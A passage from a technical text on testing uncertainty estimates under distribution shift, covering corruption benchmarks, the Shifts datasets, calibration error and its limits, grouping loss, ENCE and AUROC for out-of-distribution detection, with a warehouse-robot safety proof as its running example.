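The favourable trend also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to classify skin lesions. On corrupted medical photographs, calibration error again rose with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attributed the good ImageNet results to training methods, especially extensive pretraining on similar pictures. Such pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the Vision Transformer in their established group had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet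 and still followed the old pattern. The medical result is nevertheless more relevant to a warehouse robot, because its builders are unlikely to have millions of similar recordings.

Lehmann and colleagues found severe overconfidence in a more recent set of models. They took 16 pretrained networks, half of them built for satellite or aerial imagery, froze their weights and trained only a small final layer for each task. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under artificial cloud of severity 3. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE at that severity was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Calibration on clean data was also a poor guide to choosing a model, since the rank correlation between the 16 networks' ECE on clean images and their ECE under cloud was 0.07.

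Their ensembles helped slightly at severity 3 but not consistently at higher severities. For one network, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. This is a weak test of the 2019 finding because each ensemble consisted of five final layers sharing one fixed network. If that network represents a clouded field as a lake, all five members start from the same mistake. Hekler and colleagues tested no deep ensembles, so neither study shows whether fully separate copies of a large modern network would still do better.

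### When the corruptions are no longer new

A foggy photograph is usually an OOD input for a network trained only on ImageNet. But many newer networks have trained on web collections such as LAION, which holds hundreds of millions of pictures, and in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures there. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a network handles new conditions well, or only that its training data included these conditions.

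Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated a smaller version of this problem. Their rules discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions but allow other distortions and *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. They acknowledged that cropping, a common form of augmentation, overlaps with the shifted pictures in a companion benchmark. Web-scale training data can overlap with the benchmark even when researchers follow the rules.

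Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they considered too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour, and another pastes unrelated image patches over it. They measured how far each benchmark was from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger the more two image sets differ in the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance was about 70 for their new benchmark and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Accuracy also varied far more between models on the new pictures. However, the new distortions are less realistic, since a warehouse camera would not produce a mosaic of small photographs.

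A model can perform poorly on test pictures even if its training data includes similar ones. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested a LAION-trained version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found that the corruptions in ImageNet-C still reduced its accuracy. The benchmark is therefore still useful, but its score no longer has a single interpretation. Interpreting it requires knowing the training data, which the makers of commercial models seldom publish.

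The choice of corruptions also matters. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping if networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other. A benchmark with several overlapping kinds of blur tests much the same ability several times, so a set of 75 corruptions provides fewer than 75 independent tests.

The choice of severity can determine which model scores higher. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy as a shift grows in small steps from 0 to 2.5. At 0, a small ConvNeXt was 92% accurate and a large CLIP model 88%. At 2.5, accuracy had fallen to 77% for the ConvNeXt and 83% for the CLIP model.

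### The Shifts datasets

Natural shifts avoid the artificiality of synthetic corruptions. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses data from industrial services, mostly those of the Russian technology company Yandex, and covers weather forecasts, translation and vehicle motion. Its test data differ from the training data in ways that such services encounter in practice.

The weather data consist of 10 million rows, each for one place and time between September 2018 and September 2019. Each row has 123 meteorological features, such as station measurements and the output of conventional forecast models. The task is to predict the air temperature two metres above ground or the type of precipitation. The training and in-domain test data cover September to early April in tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted test data cover mid-May to early July in snow and polar climates.

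Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten models with different random seeds. Each model is a sequence of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For temperature, each model predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's root-mean-square temperature error rose from 1.52 degrees on the in-domain data to 2.37 degrees on the shifted data, and its accuracy on precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. A single model did worse throughout, with temperature errors of 1.60 and 2.60 degrees, so averaging reduced the temperature error more under shift (by 0.23 degrees) than without it (by 0.08).

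The cause of the decline is hard to identify because the standard partition changes season and climate together. Poor forecasts for spring in a snowy region, for example, could be due to the season or the snow. A test set with new climates in the old months would help separate the two effects. The standard partition does not include one, but researchers can build it with the published tools. The mix of outcomes also changed. Always guessing the most common precipitation type would be right 37.9% of the time on the in-domain data and 30.0% on the shifted data, so part of the fall in accuracy reflects a harder task. The ensemble's lead over this guess shrank from 30 points to 17.

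The temperature error also doesn't provide the kind of bound a proof needs. With a root-mean-square error of 2.37 degrees, up to 5.6% of forecasts could be wrong by 10 degrees or more, since $2.37^2/10^2 \approx 0.056$. This limit holds only for the places and months in the test set.

In the translation task, an ensemble of three models learns to translate English into Russian from parliamentary and news text, then is tested on Reddit posts, with their slang and missing punctuation. In the vehicle task, the models receive five seconds of traffic and predict where a vehicle will go over the next five. They train on scenes recorded in Moscow when there was no rain or snow, and the shifted test scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

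*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos et al., 2022) added two tasks. One is to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, with scans from a hospital in Lausanne as the shifted test data. The other is to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draught, and weather and sea conditions. The table lists the accuracy of a strong baseline ensemble for each task.

| Task | Measure | In-domain | Shifted |
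|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Root-mean-square error | 1.52 °C | 2.37 °C |
| Precipitation type | Accuracy | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| Translation | BLEU (overlap with a human translation, higher is better) | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Vehicle motion | Average distance from the true path, weighted by the model's confidence | 1.03 m | 1.30 m |
| Brain lesions | Overlap with expert outlines, adjusted for the amount of lesion | 71.4% | 59.5% |
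| Ship power | Root-mean-square error | 1,243 kW | 1,895 kW |

Several things change at once in the brain scans, as they do in the weather data. The hospitals use different scanners, resolutions, and rules for outlining lesions. The reference outline for each French scan is a consensus of seven experts, while each Lausanne scan has a single outline. A model could therefore lose points because it performs badly on the new scanner's images or because the Lausanne experts draw lesions differently. The score does not separate the effect of the new scanner, which is a shift in the inputs, from the effect of the new outlining rules, which is a concept shift.

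### What the ship data reveal about concept shift

The ship data allow a rough separation of the two. Over four years of recordings, marine growth builds up on the hull, so the ship needs more power to keep the same speed in the same weather. Sensors also drift, and conditions such as water temperature go unmeasured. This is concept shift, like that caused by the soapy film on the warehouse floor.

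Malinin and colleagues also built a synthetic version of this dataset. It keeps inputs from the same ship and the same division into in-domain and shifted data, but a physics formula calculates the power from those inputs alone. Unmeasured factors can't affect the power, so the only shift is in the inputs. The error of the same type of ensemble rose by 3% on the synthetic data, from 1,069 to 1,104 kilowatts, compared with 52% on the real data. Most of the increase on the real data therefore seems to come from changes that the recorded inputs don't capture. The comparison isn't exact, because the formula is simpler than a real ship and probably easier to extrapolate, but it suggests that a detector that flags only unusual inputs would have missed most of the problem.

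The physics formula also allows tests on inputs that the ship never produced. Captains slow down in storms, so the recordings contain few cases of high speed in severe weather, and a model may learn a false connection between speed and weather. Ordinary test data would not expose this error because they contain the same pattern. Malinin and colleagues therefore generated 2.5 million artificial cases that evenly cover combinations of speed, weather and the other inputs.

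The ranking of the models reversed on the artificial cases. The neural ensemble was the most accurate model on the real data, and its error on the real shifted data was 1,895 kilowatts, against 2,341 for a more rigid symbolic model from the company DeepSea. On the artificial cases, the ensemble's error was 1,446 kilowatts and the symbolic model's was 1,204.

### Natural shift in other collections

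The best-known collection of natural shifts is WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which has ten datasets of images, text and molecules. Malinin and colleagues point out that its benchmark has measured accuracy rather than uncertainty, and that it assumes each example has a domain label, such as the hospital it came from. Deployed models often lack such labels. MetaShift (Liang and Zou, 2022) groups photographs of the same object by their surroundings, for example cats indoors and cats outdoors, and provides a score for how far apart two groups are.

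Such scores make up for the fact that nobody sets the size of a natural shift. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) show why a single score is not enough in *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*. They used measurements from 15 laboratory tests at the drug company AstraZeneca, in which a model has to predict whether a compound has a desired property. For each test, they divided the data by date into five periods, trained on the earliest ones and tested on a later one. They measured how much the molecules had changed separately from how much the share of compounds with the desired property had changed.

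The share of desirable compounds and the molecules themselves usually shifted together, and more so in tests specific to one drug project. But in two cases the share changed a lot while the molecules hardly changed. A small chemical alteration may have had a large effect, or many compounds may have been close to the cut-off between desirable and undesirable. In either case, a measure of distance between inputs would have given a false impression of safety. Large shifts also impaired the popular uncertainty methods tested, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

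### Can artificial corruption stand in for natural shift?

Researchers can produce corruptions at will, without waiting for bad weather or paying for new labels. Corruptions are most useful if failures under artificial damage predict failures in the physical world. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested this for individual pictures. They applied nine types of digital corruption to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the probability each of 44 classifiers gave to the correct class. Their physical test data consisted of new camera pictures of the same photographs, shown on a screen or printed on paper.

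They ranked the photographs that each classifier had originally got right by how poorly the classifier performed on digitally corrupted versions. The worst fifth contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% of those under mild print conditions, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. When they ranked the photographs by the classifier's confidence on the uncorrupted versions, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%, so most of the predictive power was available without any corruption. Digital corruption is thus a reasonable way to decide what to test physically first. It can't replace the physical test, because a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures were outside the worst fifth.

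The comparison also involves two kinds of image degradation that leave the object itself unchanged, so success on it provides no evidence about concept shift. To imitate the fouled hull or the soapy floor, a designer would have to change a simulator's dynamics rather than the appearance of its output.

In a safety argument, gradually increasing the severity of a corruption helps to locate the point at which an uncertainty estimate starts to fail, and repeated runs can isolate the cause. Natural data can reveal causes of failure that the designer had not thought of. If an estimate works under artificial fog but fails on recordings from a new city, the natural result should count for more. If it fails under fog but works in the new city, the results are harder to interpret, because the new city may simply have been easy.

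### Tests that neither design provides

Even a perfect score on ImageNet-C could not establish an error rate as low as the warehouse example requires. If a classifier labelled all 50,000 pictures in one setting correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate in that setting is below about 6 in 100,000. The proof in that example required a radius that fails at most once in 10 million steps, a rate 600 times lower. Pooling the 75 settings would not close the gap, because they contain the same 50,000 photographs and we would have to assume that deployment consists of those corruptions in equal parts.

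Most of these benchmarks also score each prediction separately and average the results, which hides long periods of bad conditions just as the test average hid the narrow aisle. If one day in ten is foggy, and a classifier mislabels half of the camera frames in fog and none otherwise, its average error is 5%. But a robot that sets out on a foggy day gets 500 wrong labels in 1,000 frames, with no break in the fog during which it could recover.

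The vehicle task is closer to a rollout, because its models predict a path over five seconds and the score covers the whole path. But the scenes are recordings, so if a prediction leads a self-driving car to brake, the other drivers do not react, and the car never enters the situation its braking would have created. The benchmark can therefore measure how errors grow over five seconds of recorded driving, but not how they grow once the car acts on the predictions.

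The list of shifts is also fixed. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do well on a particular set of samples by luck and still fail in use, and they place more trust in findings that recur across all their tasks. That is a sensible way to choose between methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the findings will hold under a new shift, which may resemble none of the tasks.

Finally, no policy chooses the inputs in these benchmarks, so they cannot test uncertainty estimates under policy-induced shift. Shipping companies use power models to plan routes that save fuel. A route planner would tend to select routes whose consumption the model underestimates, whereas the recorded voyages reflect captains' choices. Malinin and colleagues note that their benchmark does not test decisions based on uncertainty estimates, partly because it is unclear how a route planner should use them.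 Their evenly spread artificial cases help somewhat because they do not depend on captains' habits, but an average over them gives little weight to the few cases a planner would select. A more direct test could let a planner choose routes with the learned model, calculate the power for those routes with the physics formula, and check whether the stated uncertainty covers the difference between the model's prediction and the formula's result.

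## Expected calibration error and its regression counterparts

Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from calibration, and it is the most common score for stated confidence. Ovadia and colleagues used it to compare classifiers on corrupted images. Because ECE is a difference between probabilities, a safety specification can use its units, so it is a natural candidate for the error term in a proof.

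### How to compute ECE

Let $f(X)$ be the probability that a model gives to some event, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, among all cases where it outputs a given probability, the event happens with that probability. ECE is the average departure from this:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] - f(X)\,|\,\big]$$

For a classifier with several classes, the event is usually that the model's top choice is correct, and $f(X)$ is the probability the model assigns to that choice.

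A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the usual estimate groups similar confidences into bins. It compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin and weights each gap by the bin's share of the data. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example with nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, the two lowest are empty and the rest look like this:

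| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is $\tfrac{2}{9}(0.045) + \tfrac{4}{9}(0.063) + \tfrac{3}{9}(0.200) \approx 0.104$, so confidence and accuracy differ by about 10 percentage points on average.

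This version ignores every probability except the largest. Suppose two models are both 70% confident that the road ahead is clear, but one gives the remaining 30% to a pedestrian and the other to a bird. They contribute equally to ECE, although a car should react differently to each. Computing ECE separately for each class and averaging the results addresses this.

### A constant forecast can score zero

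If seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" to every picture has an ECE of zero. Likewise, if 1% of routes through a warehouse end in a collision, a model that predicts a 1% risk for every route is perfectly calibrated, but a planner can't use it to choose between routes.

The standard fix is to use a *proper scoring rule*, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. The *Brier score* is the average of $(f(X) - Y)^2$, and the *log score* is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, consider two equally common kinds of input, one where the event happens 90% of the time and one where it happens 10%. A constant forecast of 50% and a forecast of the correct probability for each kind both have an ECE of zero, but the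 Brier score is 0.25 for the constant forecast and 0.09 for the other.

The Brier score splits into parts that show where the difference comes from. Let $Q$ be the true probability of the event given the full input, and let $C$ be the frequency of the event among all inputs that receive the same forecast. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(f - Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f - C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C - Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1 - Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

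For the constant forecast, the three terms are 0, 0.16 and 0.09. The grouping term, or *grouping loss*, comes from giving the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. The calibration and grouping terms sum to the model's regret under the Brier score, so together they measure its epistemic error. ECE measures only the calibration part.

An older form of the decomposition takes the uncertainty in the base rate, subtracts the *resolution* (how far the frequencies $C$ spread around the base rate), and adds the calibration term. Here the constant forecast gets $0.25 - 0 + 0$ and the informed one gets $0.25 - 0.16 + 0$.

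The Brier score thus penalises the useless forecast, but it mixes ignorance with randomness. A score of 0.09 is the best possible in this example but would be poor for an almost deterministic machine. Separating the two terms requires $Q$, which nobody observes. The irreducible term, like aleatoric uncertainty, also depends on which inputs the model receives.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration methods such as temperature scaling can reduce the calibration term but not the grouping term. Recalibration may even increase the grouping term, for example when it merges different confidences into one (*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, 2026).

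An ensemble that averages calibrated models can also be miscalibrated. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated models that rely on independent evidence both give it a 90% probability. Each forecast multiplies the odds by 9, so the true odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. The ensemble's average is still 90%, so it is underconfident.

### Bins and finite test sets

The ECE for the nine pictures also depends heavily on the bins. A single bin gives an ECE of 0.05, and five bins give 0.10. Ten bins give either 0.18 or 0.24, depending on whether a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes in the bin below or above that value. Larger test sets have a milder version of the same problem.

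Sampling noise pushes the binned estimate upward. If a bin holds 100 predictions that are each 90% likely to be right, the observed accuracy differs from 90% by 2.4 percentage points on average, by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences add up rather than cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Wider bins reduce the noise because they contain more predictions, but they also let overconfident and underconfident predictions offset each other, which can make the estimate too low.

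A tiny change in the forecasts can also change ECE greatly, a defect that no choice of bins can fix. Suppose half of all routes always end in a collision, the other half never do, and the model predicts 50% for every route. Its ECE is zero. If it instead predicts 49.9% for the dangerous routes and 50.1% for the safe ones, the true ECE jumps to 0.501, because every route predicted at 49.9% ends in a collision.

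The *smooth calibration error* removes this jump. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, define it as

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\big]$$

Here $h$ gives each confidence level a weight between $-1$ and $1$, and the supremum uses the weights that give the largest miscalibration. If $h$ could be any such function, the score would equal ECE. In the smooth version, the weights of two confidence levels can differ by no more than the levels themselves. In the route example, the weights for 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by only 0.002, so the score is about 0.0005, compared with an ECE of 0.501.

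Smooth calibration error is also easier to estimate. With $n$ test cases, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. But a very low score doesn't rule out large errors. In the route example, the score is 0.0005, yet the model is wrong by about 50 percentage points on every route.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, keep the original ECE as the target and estimate it without bins. They divide the test set into five parts. For each part, they fit a correction $\hat g$ on the other four and use it to judge whether each stated confidence is too low or too high. For a yes-or-no event, the estimate is the average of

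$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(f(X)) - f(X)\big)\,\big(Y - f(X)\big)$$

If $\hat g$ gets the direction right everywhere, the expected value of this average equals the ECE. Every wrong direction lowers the expected value, so the estimate is, on average, at or below the true ECE.

Berta and colleagues tested their estimator, V-ECE, against a known calibration error by taking the outputs of 176 real two-class classifiers and drawing new labels from a calibration curve they had fixed in advance. Most estimators fitted and scored on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, whereas V-ECE and its variants did so in 13 to 34%. V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the true error with two classes and 72% with more. Its advantage was clearest on tasks with more than two classes, while for ordinary two-class ECE, bins with equal numbers of predictions did about as well. V-ECE is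 a better estimator than most earlier ones, but it can't serve as an upper bound because it tends to be too low.

### A limit on every estimator

Collecting more data doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) presents a limit on how well any method can estimate *squared ECE*, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The limit applies to models that can output every value in some range of confidences.

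If a model's forecasts all lie very close to 50% but never repeat exactly, a finite test set cannot determine its squared ECE, however large the set is. Every outcome might be a fair coin toss, in which case the squared ECE is almost zero. Alternatively, each exact forecast might have a fixed outcome, with no pattern across forecasts, so that 0.50013 always precedes a collision and 0.50014 never does. The squared ECE is then about 0.25. The test set shows only one outcome per forecast, so the results look like coin tosses in both cases, and any estimator must be wrong by about 0.125 in at least one of them.

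The general limit is $c(1-c)/2$ for a model whose range of forecasts includes an interval around $c$. An estimator can still converge to the right answer for one particular model and data source. However, a proof would need a test-set size that is sufficient in every case, and nobody can give one.

Calibration error can be bounded from above if the calibration gap doesn't fluctuate too much as confidence changes. Chatterjee and Barber sort the test cases by forecast, multiply the errors $Y - f(X)$ of each pair of neighbours, and average the products. With $n = 10{,}000$ test cases, this average is within 0.031 of its expected value with at least 95% probability. The expected value differs from squared ECE by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls over the range of confidences. So even if the measured average is zero and $V$ is small, the upper bound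 on the root-mean-square gap is still about 17 percentage points.

### Errors that cancel at the same confidence

Suppose a model is 90% confident on every input. It is right every time on half of the inputs and 80% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is 0. If deployment contains only inputs from the half where it is 80% accurate, its ECE rises to 0.10. This is a pure covariate shift, and more data from the original distribution would not have raised the first ECE.

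The grouping term measures error that ECE misses. If the true probability of being right is 0.10 above the stated confidence for half of the inputs at each confidence level and 0.10 below it for the rest, ECE is zero but the grouping loss is $0.10^2 = 0.01$. In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) set out to estimate this loss for modern neural networks. They stress that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible while its confidence is still far from the true probabilities.

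Their method divides predictions into confidence bins and looks for differences within each one. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, introduced estimators that make better use of limited data. The procedure first recalibrates the model's confidence. It then fits a decision tree that looks for groups of inputs where the recalibrated confidence is consistently too high or too low, and uses separate data to measure the average error $r_j$ in each group $j$. If a share $p_j$ of the inputs falls into group $j$, then

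$$\text{grouping loss} \ge \sum_j p_j\, r_j^2$$

In the example above, a tree that separates the two halves gives errors of $+0.10$ and $-0.10$ and returns the correct value, 0.01, while a tree that does not separate them returns 0. Differences that remain inside a group always make the result too low. Squaring a noisy average makes it too high, so the estimator subtracts the expected contribution of the noise. The estimate approaches the true grouping loss as the data grow and the tree divides them more finely.

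According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, Melo and colleagues tested this on a weather dataset with over 16 million rows and known true probabilities. The grouping loss was 0.0041, which corresponds to a typical error of 6 percentage points in the recalibrated confidence. Their estimate approached this value from below and needed less data than the earlier method. They also examined 27 large language models on five tasks that involved predicting facts about people, such as whether they have a high income. After recalibration, the models still underestimated some groups, including experienced women with graduate degrees.

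Melo and colleagues found that grouping loss fell with model size and with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). They also used their estimates to decide which questions a cheap model should pass to a stronger one. This gave higher accuracy at lower cost than other methods, which is good evidence that the estimates can be used to find errors a system can act on.

For a robot, the groups might be aisles or floor types, and engineers could use a large $r_j$ to find where the world model needs work. But the tree can find only groups that appear in the labelled data.

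*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a binned score that compares the reported epistemic uncertainty with squared error. This tests the reported uncertainty itself, which ECE and grouping loss do not test. However, the score needs bins over the whole space of predictions, and there are quickly too many bins to fill.

### Rare failures

If a model is fully confident on every input, always wrong on a kind that occurs once in 10,000 cases, and right on everything else, its ECE is only 0.0001, which is excellent by the usual standards. Yet if a robot using this model meets such inputs independently at that rate at each step, about 9.5% of its 1,000-step runs contain at least one. If each causes a collision, the robot exceeds a budget of 1 collision in 10,000 runs by a factor of about 950.

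Some researchers report the largest gap in any bin instead of the average, but this doesn't help here because the failures share a bin with thousands of correct answers at the same confidence. The log score is more sensitive to them. At 99.99% confidence, the failures raise the average log loss from 0.0001 to about 0.001, and at 100% a single failure makes it infinite. But a random test set of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such failure, and then all of these scores look perfect.

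### Regression and ENCE

World models mostly predict continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, for which "correct" has no simple meaning. A common form of output is a mean $\hat y$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The *expected normalized calibration error* (ENCE) checks whether the errors are as large as $\sigma$ implies. It sorts predictions by $\sigma$, divides them into $N$ bins, and computes

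$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j - \mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}$$

$\mathrm{RMV}_j$ is the square root of the average $\sigma^2$ in bin $j$, and $\mathrm{RMSE}_j$ is the root-mean-square error in that bin. Suppose a robot's stopping predictions fall into two bins. In the first, the RMV is 2 millimetres and the RMSE is 3 millimetres, a relative gap of 0.5. In the second, the RMV is 10 millimetres and the RMSE is 9 millimetres, a relative gap of 0.1. The ENCE is the mean of the two gaps, 0.3.

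*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) applied ENCE to temperature forecasts from the Shifts weather data. An ensemble of ten models scored 1.084 and a single model scored 3.551. A bin can contribute more than 1 only if its errors are over twice as large as the model predicted, so both were severely overconfident in at least part of the data.

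Like ECE, ENCE can give a good score to constant forecasts. A model that assigns the same $\sigma$ to every prediction scores zero if that $\sigma$ equals its overall error. Lakara and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. This ratio is zero when $\sigma$ is constant, but a higher ratio does not necessarily mean better calibration. The single model had a higher ratio (0.550) than the much better calibrated ensemble (0.387).

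The many other regression metrics often give conflicting results. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared them on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, with an ensemble of five small networks for each. The metrics fell mainly into two groups: proper scoring rules and related measures of error, and metrics that compare stated frequencies or error sizes with observed ones. On one dataset, the ensemble was rated highly reliable by the scoring rules but worst of all by the other group.

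Part of this disagreement may come from the design, because ranking ensembles across datasets compares forecasts of different quantities, and several of the scoring rules depend on the units and difficulty of the task. The recalibration tests avoid this problem by comparing the same model before and after recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets. In nearly every case, at least one metric improved and another worsened by more than 3% each. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

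They also deliberately degraded artificial predictions that had the correct $\sigma$. When they distorted both the means and the standard deviations, several metrics based on frequencies wrongly improved on about half of the datasets, while ENCE correctly worsened on nearly all of them. When they only made every $\sigma$ 10% too small, most scoring rules showed no clear change. This isn't an outright failure of those rules, because for normally distributed errors the mistake raises the expected log loss by only 0.012, which can easily fall below the 3% threshold.

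Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases, and warn that it can still hide poor calibration in subgroups. A safety proof must also account for extreme errors, but ENCE only checks their typical size. If the stated and actual errors in a bin are both 5 millimetres, the bin adds nothing to ENCE. If those errors follow a normal distribution, a radius of 27 millimetres fails once in 10 million steps. Without any assumption about the distribution, guaranteeing that failure rate requires a radius of almost 16 metres (by Chebyshev's inequality, the best general bound). Whether the robot can use an aisle therefore depends on the distribution of rare errors, which ENCE does not test.

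### What ECE can give a proof

There is one setting in which ECE has exactly the form a proof needs. For any yes-or-no event, the average forecast differs from the true rate by at most the ECE. If a world model predicts the probability of a collision for each whole run, then

$$p \le \hat p + \mathrm{ECE}$$

where $p$ is the true collision rate and $\hat p$ is the average prediction. This bound needs no sum over steps and no assumption about how errors grow. But the ECE must be the true one for the deployed policy under the conditions of use, and the budget requires it to be at most 0.0001. Establishing that from data takes at least as many real runs as counting the collisions directly, the same obstacle as with the floor hatch.

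The alternative is to measure errors on earlier data and allow for the shift. Under a pure covariate shift, the average of $|f - Q|$ in deployment is at most the coverage constant $\kappa$ times its average in the test, as in Dann and colleagues' bound. For a yes-or-no event, $|f - Q|$ is the total variation distance in the simulation lemma. This bound doesn't hold for ECE. In the example with 90% confidence everywhere, deployment on the weaker half means $\kappa = 2$, so a test ECE of 0 would give a bound of 0, but the deployed ECE is 0.10. The average of $|f - Q|$ was already 0.10 in the test, so doubling it gives a valid bound of 0.20.

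That average is at least the ECE and at most the square root of the sum of the calibration and grouping terms. An upper bound on both terms would therefore be useful to a verifier, but the available estimators approach grouping loss from below. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives upper and lower bounds on how much grouping loss can worsen decisions based on a calibrated classifier, but in practice these bounds also require an estimate of grouping loss.

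ECE is more useful for rejecting a world model than for certifying one. If a cautious estimate such as V-ECE gives 0.05 for a model's one-step predictions, and the test set is large enough to rule out chance, then the average total variation distance on those data is at least about 0.05. That is 500,000 times the one-step budget of 1 in 10 million, so the proof does not hold for a policy that visits the same states.

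## AUROC for out-of-distribution detection

Computing calibration error requires correct labels, but some OOD inputs, such as the house numbers in the CIFAR-10 tests, have no correct label among the model's classes. We can still check whether a model is less certain about such inputs than about familiar ones. In *OOD detection*, a detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, such as ensemble disagreement, or simply one minus the classifier's highest probability. In a safety case, a detector could be one of the runtime monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The proof would then cover only familiar inputs, and the system would switch to a backup after an alarm.

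### How to compute AUROC

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five in-distribution inputs and four OOD inputs:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the detector catches three of the four OOD inputs, a detection rate of 75%. It also raises a false alarm on one of the five in-distribution inputs, a false-alarm rate of 20%. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve. Here the curve has a height of 0.5 up to a false-alarm rate of 0.2, then 0.75 up to 0.4, and 1 after that, so

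$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.85$$

The same AUROC can be found by counting pairs. The nine inputs form 20 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input, and the OOD input has the higher score in $3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 17$ of them, which gives $17/20 = 0.85$. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

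AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Even an AUROC of 1 therefore doesn't show that a score has units a specification can use.

Many papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. With only four OOD inputs, detecting at least 95% means detecting all four. That requires a threshold just below 0.25, which also flags two of the five familiar inputs, a false-alarm rate of 40%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that some papers use the same name for the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. For the nine scores above, that share is 50%.

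### Near and far OOD sets

A benchmark for OOD detection needs a training set and at least one other dataset with different classes. *OpenOOD* (2022) standardised these pairings. It distinguishes near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data mainly in their classes, from far-OOD sets, which also look obviously different. The second version, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenOOD v1.5*, includes these pairings:

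| Training data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet) | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet | Photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000 (SSB-hard, NINCO) | Plants and animals (iNaturalist), textures, varied web photographs (OpenImage-O) |

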